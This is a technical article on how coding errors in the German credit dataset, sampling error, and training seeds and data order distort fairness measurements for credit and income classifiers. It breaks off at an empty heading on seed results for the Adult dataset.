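The old table assigns five labels to five codes, but the data contain only four codes. As a result, codes 3 and 4 have the wrong labels, and single women appear as married or widowed men. The German table makes both errors easy to fix. Code 2 remains ambiguous because it covers both single men and women who are or have been married. The German table gives totals for each group but doesn't identify individuals, and nothing else in a row shows which group the person belongs to. It is also unclear which code applies to widowed women, since no female category mentions them.

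### What a "female" label compares

Researchers who follow the old table count code 2 as female and everyone else as male, which gives the familiar 310 women and 690 men. According to the German table, 204 of the 310 people counted as women are single men, and the 690 counted as men include all 92 single women, almost half of the women in the dataset.

The well-known sex gap in German credit's labels has more to do with marital status than with sex. On the usual reading, women's base rate is 7.5 percentage points below men's. However, about two-thirds of the "female" group are single men, and 79% of the "male" group are married or widowed men. Single men repaid less often than married or widowed men, 63% against 73%, which accounts for most of the apparent sex gap. The gap disappears when the sexes are counted correctly, with about 70% of each being good borrowers (139 of 198 women and 561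 of 802 men).

Earlier findings fit this explanation. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among 310 women, which matches code 2 exactly, and 191 among 690 men. It reports that the women were younger, had been employed for less time and were less likely to own their homes. A group made up largely of single men could easily be younger and newer in their jobs. The housing result may contain a second error, because the old table labels renters as owners. If the paper used those labels, its "women" were less likely to rent. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a network of statistical dependencies to the data and found a direct link between sex and age. This link would also be expected if the "sex" column mostly separates single men from married ones.

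Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from this column "noisy at best". The problem is worse than noise. Random mislabelling would tend to shrink a gap towards zero, whereas this code creates a gap in the labels where there was almost none. It can also hide a real one. Suppose a network's approval rate depended only on a borrower's true sex, a_w for women and a_m for men. Women are 34.2% of the "female" group and 13.3% of the "male" group, so the measured demographic parity difference would be

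(0.342 − 0.133)(a_w − a_m) ≈ 0.21(a_w − a_m)

A true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 2 points. In practice, a network's predictions also depend on age, savings and employment, which differ between single and married men. The measured gap therefore combines a weakened sex effect with a marital-status effect of unknown size.

Knowing the totals is not enough to make the test work. A network that predicts every label correctly approves 201 of the 310 people with code 2, but without the separate repayment figures in the German table, a researcher could not tell how many of those 201 were women. Women's overall approval rate would be 45 percentage points below men's if none were women, and 22 points above if all 106 women with code 2 were approved. The separate figures exist for the true labels but not for any network's predictions, so the column can't be used to determine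 even which sex a network favours.

Leaving out code 2 doesn't solve the problem either. The remaining women are all single and the remaining men have all been married, so sex and marital status can't be separated.

Another version of the data groups men and women differently. *credit* (2019), the help page for a dataset in the R package Fahrmeir, lists 402 women and 598 men, which is consistent with treating codes 2 and 4 as female. This classifies single women correctly but still counts the 204 single men as women, so just over half of the "women" are men. The gap in base rates is then about 5.5 percentage points instead of 7.5.

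### The reversed foreign-worker code

The old UCI table also reverses the foreign-worker code, so it labels 963 of the 1,000 borrowers as foreign workers. The German table lists only 37. Of these, 33 (89%) repaid as agreed, compared with 69% of the other borrowers.

Fabris and colleagues consider this error harmless for numerical results, because a network learns from the codes and not from their names. That is true for accuracy and the absolute size of a gap, but not for measures that depend on which group counts as privileged. With the old labels, a network that predicted every outcome correctly would approve 69% of "foreign workers" and 89% of the others. Its disparate impact ratio would be 0.78, so it would fail the four-fifths rule and appear to discriminate against foreign workers. With the correct labels, the ratio is 1.29, in foreign workers' favour.

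The reversal also affects some of the field's earliest results. Ruggieri and colleagues flagged foreign workers as a group to protect, but the old code would have selected the 963 borrowers who were not foreign workers. The group they called non-single women was code 2, which includes both women and men, so the lift of 1.52 they reported for it does not measure discrimination against women.

Even with the right labels, the data include too few foreign workers for most tests. Only four foreign workers had bad loans, so their false positive rate would be calculated from four people in the whole file, or about one in a test set of 200. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses foreign-worker status as a protected attribute alongside sex and four age bands. Combining all three would divide the 37 foreign workers among eight groups.

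### How the bank's sample affects the gaps

Bad loans make up 30% of German credit because whoever drew the sample heavily oversampled them. How much this matters depends on the fairness measure. If b is a group's base rate, the share of the group that a network approves is

b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR

For a given network, adding more bad loans doesn't systematically change the true or false positive rate, because each is calculated within one label. It does change the base rate, and therefore the approval share, the demographic parity difference and the disparate impact ratio.

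In a hypothetical case where 5% of the bank's loans went bad, and the sample was random within the good loans and within the bad ones, each bad loan in the file should count for about an eighth of a good one. With this weighting, the share of good loans rises from 58% to 92% for borrowers aged 25 or under, and from 73% to 96% for older ones. The disparate impact ratio of a network that predicts every label correctly rises from 0.795 to 0.96. A network trained on the file without reweighting will also overestimate how often ordinary borrowers default.

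The German credit data include only loans the bank had granted. If the bank demanded more of one group before lending, the members it accepted would tend to repay more often. The high repayment rate among foreign workers could come from stricter screening, real differences between borrowers or chance, and nobody can tell these apart without the refused applications. An equal opportunity difference calculated on these data also leaves out the good borrowers whom the bank turned away, who would matter most in a study of discrimination.

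### Which errors change the numbers

Most of the errors that Grömping corrected affect what a result means but not the result itself. For example, the old table labels the 394 borrowers with the healthiest accounts "no checking account". They are the safest borrowers in the file, with 88% good loans, so using the old labels to interpret a correct explanation of a network's behaviour makes having no account seem to help, which is absurd. Correcting the label does not change the network's accuracy or gaps.

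| Problem in German credit | Effect on a fairness result | In the corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| Single men and non-single women share a code | Changes any gap by sex | Documented, but sex is still missing |
| Foreign-worker code reversed | Same size, opposite direction | Repaired |
| Wrong labels for accounts, housing and other columns | Changes explanations only | Repaired |
| Bad loans oversampled | Changes accuracy, demographic parity and disparate impact | Documented, same sample |
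| Only granted loans included | Limits whom the result applies to | Documented, same sample |

The corrected release changes the data very little. *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a set of workshop slides by Raco, reproduces the short script that builds the release from the Munich file. The script swaps 1 and 2 in the columns for foreign worker and number of dependants, and moves the loan outcome column to the end. The other corrections are in the documentation.

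For a network with one-hot inputs, such a swap only exchanges two input columns, so retraining on the corrected file should give the same range of results, apart from random variation. Switching to the new release makes explanations readable and corrects the direction of foreign-worker gaps, but it can't make old results about sex valid.

### Papers that still use sex

Many researchers have continued to extract sex from the column since the correction. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that did so. Le Quy and colleagues split the column into sex and marital status in a survey meant to help other researchers choose datasets. They also described sex as the protected attribute in all studies of German credit, although several had used age.

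*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) still uses gender as the protected attribute on both datasets. Its method estimates how much each feature contributes to unfairness by comparing models trained with and without it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.94 for fairness on German credit and 0.85 on Adult, where higher is fairer. Little and colleagues suggest that financial attributes in credit data are more evenly distributed across demographic groups than the factors behind income. But on German credit they compared a group that was probably two-thirds single men with a group of mostly married men, which can make a real gap between women and men look small. They also note that their results agree with other studies of the same datasets, but this is weak support if those studies used the same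 mislabelled groups.

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) chooses sex as the attribute to test, citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's equal treatment act. The legal reason is sound, but the data can't support the test. The paper uses a shortened, nine-attribute version of the dataset in which sex already has its own column, so a researcher who starts from that version never sees the shared code and has little reason to suspect a problem. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* does describe the original five-way code and the two groups made from it, so readers can at least see that the data was regrouped.

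R users can load the corrected data from the package described in R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}*, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository released an updated version in 2020, so lack of access doesn't explain the habit. But the repository still offers the 1994 file, whose page still gives code 2 as "female : divorced/separated/married".

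## How far a fairness gap can move by chance

The German credit dataset records age reliably, so comparing younger with older borrowers avoids the coding errors that make comparisons by sex unreliable. But only 190 of the 1,000 borrowers are 25 or under, and a test set contains a fraction of those. Even a network that approved younger and older borrowers at the same rate across the whole population would show a gap in approval rates on almost any test set of that size.

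### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a trained network would approve a share p of some group in the population, and the test set contains n members of the group, drawn independently and at random. One person's outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n people divides the variance by n:

Var(measured rate) = p(1 − p) / n

The two groups in a demographic parity difference contain different people, so their chance errors are independent, and the variances add even though one rate is subtracted from the other. The square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap:

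SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ]

About 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, so the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 SE is a 95% confidence interval. The true rates are unknown, so researchers use the measured ones in the formula. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proves that this works for large groups and extends the result to other measures. For equal opportunity, n₀ and n₁ count only the people whose true label is favourable.

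### German credit by age

German credit has no official test file. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) used a common solution, a 70/30 split that keeps the mix of labels and age groups roughly the same in both parts. That leaves 300 test loans, about 57 of them to people aged 25 or under and 243 to older people. If the network approves 70% of each group,

SE = √(0.21/57 + 0.21/243) = 0.067

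or 6.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is 13 points either way, almost as large as the 15-point age gap in the labels themselves. The 57 younger borrowers account for four-fifths of the variance, so adding older borrowers to the test set would hardly help. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 2,100 test loans with the same age mix, more than twice as many as the whole file contains.

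Measures that use the true labels split each age group into good and bad loans, so each rate is calculated from fewer people. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports 110 good and 80 bad loans among the 190 younger borrowers, or about 33 and 24 in the test set. A network that is 75% accurate and approves 70% of borrowers must have a true positive rate of about 82% and a false positive rate of about 42%. If both age groups share those rates, the standard error is 7.3 points for the equal opportunity difference and 11.8 points for the gap in false positive rates.

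Fixed pass marks don't account for this chance variation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares its method with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that rule would flag a network with no true age gap on about one test set in seven.

The disparate impact ratio R has a standard error too. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derived it with the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the true value. For independent groups their result simplifies to

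SE(R) ≈ R · √[ (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀) + (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) ]

The perfectly accurate German credit network has a ratio by age of 0.795. On 300 new loans from the same population, the standard error of that ratio would be about 0.095, so the measured ratio could easily fall between 0.61 and 0.98. The network would pass the four-fifths rule about half the time.

### Adult by sex

According to the UCI codebook, Adult's official test file is a random third of the data, so it should contain about 5,400 women and 10,880 men. About 590 of those women and 3,310 of the men earn more than $50,000.

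For demographic parity, the base rates of 10.9% and 30.4% can stand in for a network's predictions:

SE = √(0.109 × 0.891/5,400 + 0.304 × 0.696/10,880) = 0.006

That is 0.6 points, on a gap of nearly 20. For equal opportunity, the 4,810 or so women below the income threshold drop out of the calculation. With a true positive rate of 60% for both sexes,

SE = √(0.24/590 + 0.24/3,310) = 0.022

The standard error is now 2.2 points, more than three times as large, even with the same test file and network. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) similarly found wider intervals for equal opportunity on the reconstructed Adult data than on a law school dataset with more favourable labels.

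| Gap | People in the smaller and larger group | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit by age, demographic parity | 57 and 243 | 6.7 points | ±13.2 |
| German credit by age, equal opportunity | 33 and 177 | 7.3 points | ±14.3 |
| German credit by age, false positive rate | 24 and 66 | 11.8 points | ±23.1 |
| Adult by sex, demographic parity | 5,400 and 10,880 | 0.6 points | ±1.2 |
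| Adult by sex, equal opportunity | 590 and 3,310 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |

On Adult, the demographic parity gap between the sexes is too large to be due to chance in the test sample. But if one method's equal opportunity difference is 2 points smaller than another's, that could easily be due to chance, at least when the two methods were tested on different people. When they are tested on the same file, they share much of the sampling error, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than you would expect from their separate intervals.

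Accuracy is also a rate, so it can serve as a rough check on these calculations. When *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* trained boosted trees on 20 random splits, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.3 points on German credit and 0.2 on Adult. The binomial formula gives 2.3 and 0.3. The scale is right, but the close agreement is partly luck, because new splits also change the training data and reuse the same people, which the formula doesn't account for.

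### Absolute gaps are biased upwards

Many papers drop the sign and report only the size of the gap. Chance errors then stop cancelling. If the true gap is zero, signed gaps average zero over many test sets, while absolute gaps average

E|gap| = SE · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 SE

For German credit by age, that is 5.4 points, so a perfectly balanced network would appear to have a gap of that size on average. Averaging over more test sets would not remove this bias. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With a true gap of one standard error, the average absolute gap is 1.17 standard errors, and with a true gap of two it is 2.02. Adult's demographic parity gap by sex is so many standard errors from zero that the bias doesn't matter there.

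Chance produces larger gaps when more than two groups are compared. A common summary of the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. For a network with a true approval rate of 70% for every group, tested on 300 loans, the expected difference is 4.2 percentage points with two groups of equal size and 13.8 with five. A researcher who compared an attribute with two groups against one with five would therefore find the network much less fair on the second, even though neither attribute has a true gap.

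Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary they examined, by proof for some and by simulation for the rest. For the variance of the group rates, they could calculate it exactly:

E[measured variance] = true variance + average of the squared standard errors

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. Researchers often compute intervals by resampling the test records with replacement, which adds noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each resampled value. In 1,000 simulations with 100 equally sized groups and no true differences, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time.

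They then tested gradient boosted trees on Adult, with five race categories and eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero for both. This variance gives a group of a few people the same weight as the white majority, so noise in the tiny groups can hide a real difference between two large ones. The result shows that the summary was unreliable, but not whether the trees treated the larger groups equally.

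### Reporting the best seed

Choosing the seed with the smallest gap biases the reported gap toward zero. Suppose a network's true age gap is −10 points and measured gaps vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher who trains five networks and reports the gap closest to zero will report about −5 points on average. With ten networks, the average will be about −4. This bias can't be relied on to cancel the upward bias of absolute gaps, because its size depends on how many runs the researcher discarded, which papers rarely disclose.

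Whether the chosen network is really fairer depends on where the variation between seeds comes from. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) examined the equivalent question for accuracy by training a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and scoring every run on two halves of the test set. After 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

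An exception was training for only four epochs, after which runs that did well on one half of the test data tended to do well on the other half too. The same happened when Jordan fine-tuned the large version of the language model BERT, whose training is unstable. Real differences between seeds also grew when the test images differed in kind from the training images. Small networks trained on 700 loans could resemble either the stable or the unstable cases, and Jordan's results concern accuracy on images and text, so they don't show whether fairness gaps behave the same way. A safe procedure is to choose the seed on validation data and report its gap on test data that played no part in the choice.

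### Separating retraining from the test sample

The law of total variance splits a quantity's variance into the variance of its conditional averages and the average of its conditional variances. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses it to separate the effect of the training sample on a network's predictions from the effect of the seed. The same law can take in the test sample. Let S be the training data, O the random draws during training, T the test data, G the measured gap, and g the gap the trained network would have over the whole population. If the test data are independent of the training data,

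Var(G) = Var_S(E_O[g | S]) + E_S[Var_O(g | S)] + E[Var_T(G | S, O)]

The three terms measure, in order, how much the true gap varies with the training sample, how much it varies with the seed, and how far the gap measured on the test sample is from the true gap. A bank judging one finished network needs only the last term, while a researcher judging a training method needs all three.

Many papers train with five seeds on one split and report the standard deviation as an error bar. Because the training and test data never change, adding more seeds can't make the error bar include all of the last term.

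An invented case shows how much goes missing. Of the German credit borrowers, suppose that 60% are approved under every seed, 20% under none, and the remaining 20% are borderline cases whom the network approves half the time, each independently of the others. Overall approval is 70% and the standard error for one network is 6.7 points, as before. Between seeds on one test set, only the borderline people change. Each of them contributes a variance of 0.25, or 0.05 when averaged over everyone, so the standard deviation of the gap between seeds is

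√(0.05/57 + 0.05/243) = 0.033

or 3.3 points. The other 5.9 points come from who happens to be in the test set, for instance a few too many younger people whom every network refuses. All the seeds share that error. (The two parts combine as squares: 3.3² + 5.9² is about 6.7².)

| Seeds averaged | Standard error calculated from the seeds | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 6.1 points |
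| 100 | 0.3 points | 5.9 points |

Even the last column leaves out the effect of a new training sample.

In this example, the variation between seeds is also misleading in the other direction. Every network has the same true gap, yet the measured gaps differ by several points, because a different handful of borderline people gets through each time. Jordan proves that the variance of accuracy between seeds on a test set overstates the variance of true accuracy, and gives an unbiased estimate of the latter for a test set of n people:

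n/(n − 1) · [ variance between seeds − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ ]

Here vᵢ is the variance, across seeds, of whether the network classifies person i correctly. The subtracted sum is the variation that independent changes of this kind would produce by themselves. For the image classifier, subtracting it reduced the standard deviation between seeds from about 0.15 points to 0.03. A similar subtraction, done separately in each group, works approximately for a fairness gap. Researchers who save every run's predictions can do it without further training.

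Jordan also derives a simple formula for two-class problems. The variance in test accuracy between seeds is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples, if the share of runs that choose a class matches how often that class is correct and true accuracy barely varies between runs. With a 25% error rate on 300 loans, the accuracy of equally good networks would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The matching condition held approximately for Jordan's image networks. Networks that all make the same mistakes would violate it, and their accuracy would vary less.

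### Why overlapping splits are not independent

Redrawing the split brings in the test sample, but the new test sets still come from the same 1,000 people. Two random test sets of 300 loans share 90 on average, and the matching training sets share 490 of their 700. Results from different splits are therefore correlated. If each has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of K results has variance

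σ² · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

which approaches ρσ² and not zero as K grows.

Averaging over more splits cannot reduce the standard error from the test sample below 3.7 points, the figure for all 190 younger and 810 older borrowers, because the splits reuse the same loans. A researcher who treated 20 splits as independent would divide the standard error for one split, 6.7 points, by √20 and report 1.5 points. The correct figure is about 3.9 points, before counting any variation in the trained networks.

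*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) builds this correction into K-fold cross-validation, in which each of K parts of the data serves once as the test set. The training sets overlap, although the test parts don't. The method adds up the correct and incorrect predictions from all the parts and divides the totals by 1 + (K − 1)ρ to get an effective number of independent cases. With ten parts and the common approximation ρ = 1/K, German credit's 1,000 predictions count as 526, and its 190 younger borrowers count as 100. The standard error of the gap between age groups rises from 3.7 to 5.1 points.

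The main weakness is that ρ can't be observed directly. Barrainkua and colleagues note that setting it to 1/K suits stable methods and models that are simple relative to the training data. A network with 81,000 adjustable parameters trained on fewer than a thousand loans is neither. They estimate a separate ρ for each method by comparing its variance with that of a stable reference method. This is more sensible than using one value for all methods, but it relies on variance estimates that are deliberately too high.

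### Where the formulas fail

The normal approximation breaks down in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* gives an extreme example from Adult, a test set with two girls under 18 in the race category "Other". The paper's boosted trees predicted a low income for both, so p(1 − p) is zero and the girls contribute nothing to the standard error. The formula gives a 95% interval for the gap from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. Resampling gives the same interval because every resample of the two girls contains only low-income predictions.

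For such cases, the paper uses a Bayesian method, which it applies whenever any combination of group and prediction has fewer than 30 people. The method starts from a prior equivalent to one imaginary person in each combination, adds the real counts, and draws many plausible sets of rates from the result. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points. With a prior based on the training data, it runs from about −24 to +1. When the interval depends this much on the prior, the data contain almost no information about the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same pair of tests.

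Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If 90% of all people receive the unfavourable prediction, the test can find a disadvantage only in a group of at least 35, and at that size every member must have received that prediction. If the refusal rate is 30%, about the rate in German credit, at least six people in a group of ten must be refused before the test finds a disadvantage. The paper also applies its 5% error rate to each group separately. Combining Adult's race, age and sex categories produces nearly 90 groups, so four or five would fail by chance even if the classifier treated all groups alike.

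Another reason to doubt independence on Adult is that the data come from a survey of households, as Ding and colleagues explain. Many rows therefore describe people who live together, often with similar education and incomes. Members of a household usually share a race, so the effective sample size for a race gap is smaller than the row count, and the true standard error is larger than one calculated by assuming independence. For a sex gap, the true standard error could instead be smaller, because a husband and wife are in different groups and part of what they share cancels when the groups are compared.

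German credit oversamples bad loans, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. This does not invalidate intervals for true and false positive rates if the sampling was random within each label, but an interval for demographic parity does not apply to the bank's actual mix of loans. The formulas also assume that the researcher fixed the network before looking at the test labels. Stopping training when the test gap looks best, or tuning the decision threshold on test data, breaks that assumption just as choosing the best seed does.

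An interval does not account for errors in the data. Besse and colleagues report a disparate impact ratio of 0.77 by "origin" in German credit's labels, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Those numbers match the reversed foreign-worker code, so Besse and colleagues almost certainly used it. With the correct labels, the interval runs from about 1.15 to 1.46, in foreign workers' favour. It is wide mainly because the dataset has only 37 foreign workers.

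## Experiments that retrain the same network with different seeds

In a retraining experiment, a researcher trains the same network again with new random seeds, tests it on the same people, and measures how much the gap changes. The sampling formulas don't cover this variation because they describe a single trained network tested on different people. Ganesh and colleagues ran the most thorough retraining experiment. Their main dataset was ACSIncome rather than Adult, and they did not test German credit, so how well their results transfer depends on how similar the training is.

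### Separating the starting weights from the data order

Ganesh and colleagues used the 2018 ACSIncome records for California, which cover 195,665 people with ten features each. Sex was the protected attribute and also one of the inputs. They put 70% of the people in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, and kept that split throughout. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained for 300 epochs with no fairness correction. The batch size was 128, so each epoch had about 1,070 weight updates.

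One seed fixed the starting weights, and the other fixed the initial order of the training records. The program reshuffled the records in a predictable way at every epoch, so their order changed from epoch to epoch but was identical across runs with the same data-order seed.

The researchers trained 50 networks in each of three conditions: changing the seeds for both the starting weights and the data order, changing only the seed for the starting weights, or changing only the seed for the data order. They compared each network's average odds difference after the last epoch. The range was about as wide when only the data order changed as when both changed, but much narrower when only the starting weights changed.

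The average odds difference also kept jumping from one epoch to the next within each run, even though accuracy had levelled off by epoch 100. It had still not settled in a run extended to 3,000 epochs.

### What a correlation of 0.94 means

Ganesh and colleagues calculated the correlation between the gaps of two runs, matched by epoch from epoch 100 to epoch 300, and averaged it over all pairs of runs. The average correlation was 0.94 for runs with the same data order and different starting weights. For runs with the same starting weights and different data orders, it was 0.04, so their gaps rose and fell almost independently.

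A simple model helps to interpret the 0.94. Suppose the gap of run i at epoch t is

G_i(t) = c_i + O(t) + e_i(t)

where c_i is a constant for the run, O(t) is the effect of the data order, which all the runs share, and e_i(t) is everything else. If O and e are independent, the correlation between two runs is

Var(O) / [Var(O) + Var(e)]

so the data order accounts for about 94% of the variance from epoch to epoch. It does not account for 94% of the gap itself, most of which may come from the data and be the same in every run. The constant c_i drops out of the formula, so two runs could have a correlation of 0.94 even if one gap were always five points above the other. The narrow range of final gaps in the runs with a shared order rules that out here.

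The pattern held for other data, measures and settings:

| Setting | Same order, new starting weights | Same starting weights, new order |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, equal opportunity | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| ACSEmployment (predicting who has a job) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
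| ACSIncome, larger network (2,048 and 64 units) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Dropout weakened the pattern most. In this code, every run made the same dropout draws at a given epoch. Networks with different starting weights use their hidden units differently, so switching off the same units affects each network differently. This could explain the fall to 0.80. The shared draws could also explain why the other correlation rose to 0.13.

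### Why data order dominates

Each update lowers the loss on one batch, regardless of its effect on the other records. Once accuracy has levelled off, the updates mostly move the weights back and forth, and the fairness gap at the end of training depends on the most recent updates.

The make-up of the batches suggests why those pushes affect some groups more than others. If a group makes up a share q of the training data, a batch of m records contains mq of its members on average. The standard deviation of that number, as a fraction of the average, is roughly

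√[ (1 − q) / (mq) ]

In Adult, women who earn more than $50,000 are about 3.6% of the records. A batch of 128 contains between four and five of them on average, and the number typically varies by 46% from batch to batch. Men below the income threshold are about 46% of the records, and their number varies by only 9%. After a few batches with hardly any high-earning women, the network is likely to predict lower incomes for women like them until later batches correct this. Larger batches reduce the variation, which falls to 16% for high-earning women in batches of 1,024.

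German credit has the same problem on a smaller scale. Bad loans to borrowers aged 25 or under make up 8% of the dataset, so a batch of 32 contains two or three of them on average, and about one batch in 15 contains none.

Starting weights may matter so little because many different sets of weights describe the same network. If two hidden units swap places, along with all their connections, the predictions stay the same. Ganesh and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, citing research suggesting that separately trained networks often arrive at the same solution with the units in a different order.

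### One final epoch can shift the gap

Ganesh and colleagues tested the effect of recent updates directly. They saved 1,000 partly or fully trained networks from 50 runs, all past epoch 100, and trained each one further on the same sequence of batches. The networks' gaps moved closer together as they trained on more of the same batches. After one shared epoch in a randomly chosen order, the spread had shrunk considerably, even though the networks had different starting weights and training histories.

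The last batches determined the size of the final gaps. All the networks moved towards a small gap when the common sequence came from the end of an epoch that had produced a small gap on the validation data, and towards a large gap when the epoch had produced a large one.

The team then designed specific orders for the training records. They filled the last part of an epoch with batches that had a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women and moved the leftover records to the start, so the network still saw every record exactly once. At each ratio, they trained 50 fully trained networks for one more epoch in this order. Group accuracy changed substantially, while overall accuracy changed little, except at extreme ratios.

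A single epoch with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women reduced the average odds difference about as much as established mitigation methods did. With one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women, the difference became larger than in the ordinary network. Combining the equal ratio with reweighing, which already gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label, overcorrected and produced a large difference against men.

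By reordering the training data, a developer could widen or narrow the fairness gap without changing the data itself or the network's design, and with little change in accuracy. An auditor who checked only those three things would miss it. Random shuffling will rarely make the last part of the training order as unbalanced as in the deliberately designed orders, but it does produce milder imbalances, which is why ordinary runs differ.

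### Why small groups' predictions are the least settled

Ganesh and colleagues divided people by sex and true label and counted how many in each of the four groups had their prediction change at least once after epoch 100. High-earning women were the smallest group, and the share of them whose prediction changed was almost twice as high as in any other group. The groups ranked in the same order on two separate estimates of the network's uncertainty. The smallest group also had the least stable predictions on the other two datasets.

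They attribute this to under-representation. A group with few training examples has less influence on the weights, so training constrains the network's predictions for that group less. This is plausible, but group size may not be the only cause. High-earning women may also be harder to distinguish from other women using the ten features, which would put their predicted probabilities near the 0.5 threshold, where a small change in probability can change the decision. With only four groups per dataset, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Training with more high-earning women from the same population would help separate them.

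Whatever the cause, the least stable predictions in the data determine women's true positive rate, one of the two rates in the equal opportunity difference.

Individual predictions can change between seeds while the demographic parity difference barely moves. Suppose retraining with a new seed changed 6% of the decisions in an ACSIncome test set of about 39,000 people, about half of them women. If the changes were independent of each other, they would nearly cancel out, and the demographic parity difference would typically move by only about 0.25 percentage points. For it to move much more than that, many decisions in one group must change in the same direction, which a run of unusual batches could easily cause.

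### Whether epochs can stand in for runs

Training 50 networks takes a lot of compute, especially when they are large. The order of the training data in the last epoch largely determines the gap, and every epoch uses a new random order. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose training one network, recording its gap after every epoch once accuracy has levelled off, and using the spread of those values to estimate the spread between runs. Fifty epochs from one run would then replace 50 separate runs.

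They compared the gaps from 200 runs at epoch 300 with those from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.71. They describe this as the probability that the distributions are the same, but it is the probability of a difference at least this large if they are the same. With about 200 values on each side, the test would only detect a difference above roughly 0.14, so the result supports the shortcut but doesn't prove that the two distributions match.

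The shortcut also depends on several conditions, which the experiments met on ACSIncome but which may fail elsewhere.

The shortcut requires training to have levelled off. With batches of 1,024 or a learning rate ten times smaller, their networks had not converged after 300 epochs and the gap was still drifting downwards, so the spread across epochs reflected both that trend and random variation. Han and colleagues' benchmark uses batches of 1,024 on Adult, so anyone applying the shortcut there should first check for a trend.

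One epoch must also be long enough to override the effects of earlier training. An epoch has 1,070 updates on ACSIncome but, with Han and colleagues' batch sizes, only about 30 on Adult and just over 20 on German credit. After so few updates, much of the effect of earlier training could remain. Neighbouring epochs would then have similar gaps, and a short stretch of them would understate the spread between runs.

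The shortcut of using the epochs of one training run in place of many retrained networks works only if the starting weights have little influence, which seems most doubtful on German credit. A network with tens of thousands of parameters can fit the 700 training loans almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero, so later updates hardly change the network, and different runs may stay near different solutions. Ganesh and colleagues did not test a dataset this small. A researcher could check the shortcut on German credit in minutes by training 50 small networks and comparing them with the epochs of one.

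### When even the seed is the same

Fixing every seed does not always make training repeatable. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained networks 16 times with the same data, starting weights, data order, software and hardware. The results still differed, because programs that split work among many processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and computers round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order. Over thousands of updates, these tiny differences can lead to different networks.

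One study tested 27 training techniques on image data, using seven fairness measures. Of the 189 combinations of technique and measure, the one that varied most between runs was the demographic parity difference of a network that classified celebrity photographs. Over 16 runs, it ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points, a spread of 12.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. For an ordinary network that labelled objects in photographs, the range was below 0.1 points, partly because the measure averaged over many kinds of object.

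Even smaller differences between runs could change whether a network passed a fairness test. On a disparate impact scale where 0 is equality and the limit is 20%, one network scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, so it passed only in the first. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 11 included repeated identical runs.

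None of their data were tables of personal records, and the effect is probably much smaller for the networks that researchers train on Adult and German credit. Ganesh and colleagues could reproduce a training run exactly by fixing both seeds. Rounding also matters much less after training. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a trained network fixed and changed only the arithmetic used to evaluate it. On an employment task, an Apple graphics processor's faster, less precise setting changed 31 of 75,763 decisions. Their main tests of arithmetic alone changed no pass or fail verdicts.

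### Seed results on Adult

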